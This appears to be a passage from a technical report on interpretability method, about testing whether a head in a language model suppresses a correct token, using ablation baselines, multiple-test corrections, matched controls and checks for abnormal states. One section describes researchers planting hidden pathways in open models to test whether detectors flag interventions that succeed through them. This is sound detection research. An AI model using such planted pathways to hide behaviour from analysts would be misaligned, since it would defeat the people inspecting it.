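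Halawi and colleagues had some evidence of this kind for GPT-J, the model in which they found heads that copy wrong labels. When the examples in the prompt were wrong, logit-lens predictions after layer 16 were more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset. To guard against default answers on tasks with two labels, they counted the right label as the model's choice only if its probability was above its median over the dataset. An edit that made one label more likely on every item would not improve this score.

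But zeroing the late layers did not always recover the right label. With those layers zeroed, accuracy averaged 47.7% after wrong examples and 64.0% after correct ones, so on some items the wrong examples had already caused the error by layer 16.

### The head's effect on the margin

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a head's effect, so the investigator should repeat the removal, replacing the head's output with zero, an average and several resampled outputs in turn. The baseline usually changes the size of the effect too. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed induction heads in two ways and measured how strongly models still continued a repeated sequence in order. Replacing the heads' attention scores with averages had a similar but weaker effect compared with blocking their attention entirely.

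A head may also lower the margin only because it erases what an earlier component wrote. To check this, the investigator can remove the earlier component as well. If the margin returns to its original value, the two writes were cancelling each other, and neither carries much information about Finland.

### False suppressors among 144 heads

Suppose that none of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads suppresses the target, but that each removal changes the margin by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a prompt starts with a margin of −0.2, each head has about a 2% chance of putting the target ahead. If the heads' effects are independent,

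expected number of false suppressors = 144 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.98^144 ≈ 0.95

About three heads will therefore look like suppressors. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 20 will. Repeating the test on the same prompt doesn't help, because the model computes the same logits again, apart from rounding. A prompt with a margin of −1 would be much safer, because a false suppressor would have to change the margin by ten standard deviations.

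The usual remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. Suppose the investigator tests the three heads on ten new prompts that are just as close. A head with only a 2% chance of flipping each prompt has about a 0.09% chance of flipping three or more, so the chance that at least one of the three heads does so is about 0.3%. If the investigator had tested all 144 heads on those prompts, that chance would be about 12%. Requiring at least four flips instead of three would reduce it to about 0.4%.

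The new prompts should differ from the first in wording and subject, because otherwise they may share the incidental feature that made its output flip. Halawi and colleagues met this standard by choosing their five heads on a toy dataset and testing them on 14 other datasets.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares false findings in this field to a 2009 brain-imaging result. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found brain areas that seemed to respond, because their analysis didn't correct for the number of areas tested. The paper reproduces the error with an untrained, randomly initialised BERT. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

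A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. Other false findings survive it because they are larger than chance would produce, but no larger than the effects the same analysis produces on a network with random weights. The paper therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on such networks or on partly trained checkpoints. Someone without the model's weights can't do this, but can compare the suspected component with others in the same model.

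### Matched components and side effects

Removing any head from an important layer may disturb the answer. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) controlled for this by separately removing random heads, matching the number of induction heads removed from each layer. An investigator should also choose control heads whose outputs are similar in size to those of the heads being tested, because removing a large output disturbs later layers more, whatever its direction. The investigator can measure these sizes from recorded activations and needs only live access to the model to remove the control heads.

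Several further checks can distinguish a suppressor from a general disturbance:

| Check | Result that supports suppression | Result that counts against it or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model already answers correctly | Few answers become wrong | As many answers become wrong as become right |
| Change in margin | The margin rises even where the target stays behind | Only near-tied prompts change |
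| Other rivals | "Helsinki" stays ahead of "Stockholm" and "the" | A different wrong token takes the lead |
| Ordinary text | Loss hardly changes | Loss rises |
| Prompts where the target is wrong | "Helsinki" doesn't gain after "The capital of Sweden is" | "Helsinki" gains everywhere |

As L10H7 illustrates, a component can suppress the correct token on the chosen prompts even if removing it raises loss on ordinary text, but that increase makes permanent removal a poor fix.

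Correct answers are an especially useful check when the margins are small. Suppose an investigator tests 100 prompts that the model narrowly gets wrong and 100 that it narrowly gets right. If removing a head corrects 12 answers and spoils 11, the removal has probably just shaken the model. If it corrects 12 and spoils two, random flips in both directions would produce a split at least that favourable only about 0.6% of the time. (The study of attention patterns in StarCoder2 also tested heads on both right and wrong answers.)

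### Destroying an answer and installing another

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons between selected and random components. The comparison used Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the MLP blocks using rarely active features. An attribution graph shows how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the output. The graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained 1,182 features.

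Birardi and Paulo sorted such features into labelled groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", by how they responded to related prompts. To test the labels, they tried to swap one answer for another. For example, in a prompt about a city in Indiana, they pushed down the features for Indiana and its capital, pushed up those for Minnesota and its capital, and checked whether "Indianapolis" disappeared and "Saint Paul" appeared.

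For comparison, each swap was repeated with the same number of random features in each layer, taken from outside the labelled groups. The table shows the percentage of swaps that had each effect at the default settings.

| Subject of the prompts | Old answer gone: labelled | Old answer gone: random | New answer appears: labelled | New answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8 | 83.4 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
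| Authors | 64.4 | 88.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Company founders | 64.4 | 87.4 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Painters | 37.8 | 74.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

Random features destroyed the old answer more often than labelled ones in three of the four sets, but almost never produced the new one. After a search for the best groups and strengths, the labelled features produced the new answer in 18.9% to 77.8% of swaps. A search over strengths left the random features at 7.6% or less. (For state capitals, the random figure fell from 4.6% to 0.7% after the search, which is odd for a result that takes the best of several attempts.)

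The disappearance of "Turku" is therefore weak evidence about the component an investigator removed. The appearance of "Helsinki" is also weak evidence if it was already in second place, because anything that knocks out "Turku" will then restore it. Random features rarely installed a chosen answer in these swaps, but the chosen answers belonged to a different prompt, so the model was unlikely to give them. For a close runner-up, the more relevant rate is how often random features destroyed the old answer. A target's return from far down the ranking is harder to explain by accident.

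The percentages don't apply to removing one head. In ten swaps of state capitals for which Birardi and Paulo give counts, the edit changed between 130 and 282 features. It raised some features while lowering others, so the results don't show how often removal alone would have destroyed the answer.

A rise in the target's logit can mislead as well. Birardi and Paulo examined swaps in which both answers' logits fell at first but the new answer overtook the old one. For state capitals, the new answer's logit later rose above its normal level in 92% of these cases with labelled features and 29% with random ones. For authors, the figures were 92% and 89%, so the rise barely distinguished labelled features from random ones.

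They also found a mistake in one of their controls, which compared the labelled features with the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels. The control at first succeeded for 63% to 82% of the states because the program used the labels to choose the best subset of the influential features. When the program no longer used the labels, the control succeeded for 2% to 12%. A control should have as many attempts as the suspected component, but it should not use information from the hypothesis under test. For example, an investigator who tries ten strengths on a suspected head should also try ten on each random head.

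### Right answers from abnormal states

An intervention can also produce the target through a route that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect interventions to create abnormal states. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

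Grant and colleagues also found abnormal states when they applied three common methods to real networks. Such states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call them "pernicious" if they activate a hidden pathway, because the result can then seem to confirm a false hypothesis.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four open models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, to test whether researchers can detect such cases. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could respond when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. The interventions were meant to change the model's choice between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

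One warning sign is an edited activation that is far from normal ones. The library *reward-lens* measures this with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags a patched activation if the distance is above 2, and classifies it as pernicious if the patch also has a large enough effect on the result.

Liu and Chen measured how often such distances rank a success through a hidden pathway above a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway. Two other distance measures scored below 0.5 in every test with "he" and "she", so the false successes tended to look more normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needed a larger change.

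Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. They record the range of each later neuron in normal runs that give the same answer, then repeat the intervention with those neurons held within their ranges:

score = margin lost by holding the neurons in range / typical margin on normal prompts

If the margin rises, the score is zero. A high score means the answer depended on abnormal activity. The score's performance at ranking false successes above genuine ones was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, performance fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also moves the activations towards nearby normal patterns did better in most of these cases, but was no better than guessing for "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B.

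To test a restored "Helsinki", the investigator could record the range of each neuron's activation on prompts where the model already answers "Helsinki", then remove the head while keeping later neurons within those ranges. This requires live access to neurons, but not gradients or weights. This use is extrapolated from the work of Liu and Chen, who edited the residual stream of open models instead of removing heads. Self-repair can also make the score too high.

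In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds scored above 1. The same threshold caught 80% to 94% of false successes when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, so such pathways seem rare on these tasks. It caught at most 2.6% of false successes when the pathways used only abnormal combinations, so the low rate in the unmodified models is almost no evidence of how common those pathways are.

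A restored token is better evidence after a plain removal than after an investigator has adjusted gates, multipliers or directions until the token appeared. Liu and Chen trained a search for the direction that best switched "he" and "she" in models with planted pathways. When the pathways were of the types that push neurons out of range, they supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of the search's successes.

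### What each level of access permits

If all four premises pass these tests, the investigator can conclude that the head suppressed the target on prompts like those tested, relative to the chosen baselines, but not that it is the only suppressor or that it behaves the same way on other text. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, for example when researchers call the components they found "the circuit". These ratings depend on the usual meanings of verbs such as "encodes", so the ratings measure loose wording more than false findings.

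Joshi and colleagues distinguish associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions. Such claims are easier to verify in a removal test, because the investigator can rerun the same prompt with the head's write set to zero and later components free to respond, and see what the model outputs. But the claim "without the head, the model would have answered 'Helsinki'" is incomplete until the investigator states the baseline and what stayed fixed.

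Someone with output access can also establish causes, but only those in the prompt. The table gives the strongest conclusion at each level, assuming the relevant controls succeed.

| Level of access | Strongest conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Removing this sentence from the prompt makes the target more frequent | Whether any component suppresses the target, since two different networks can have identical outputs |
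| Token probabilities | This sentence lowers the target's margin by a measured amount | The same |
| Recorded activations | In this run, the component's write directly lowered the margin by an estimated amount | Whether the target would have won without the component |
| Live access | Replacing the component's output with a stated baseline restores the target on new prompts, more often than replacing matched components does and with few correct answers lost | Whether other components also suppress the target, and whether an abnormal combination of activations produced the result |
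| Weights and gradients | The same, with an account of what triggers the component and which tokens it lowers, tested against networks with random weights | Whether the account is the only one that fits, and whether it holds on untested text |
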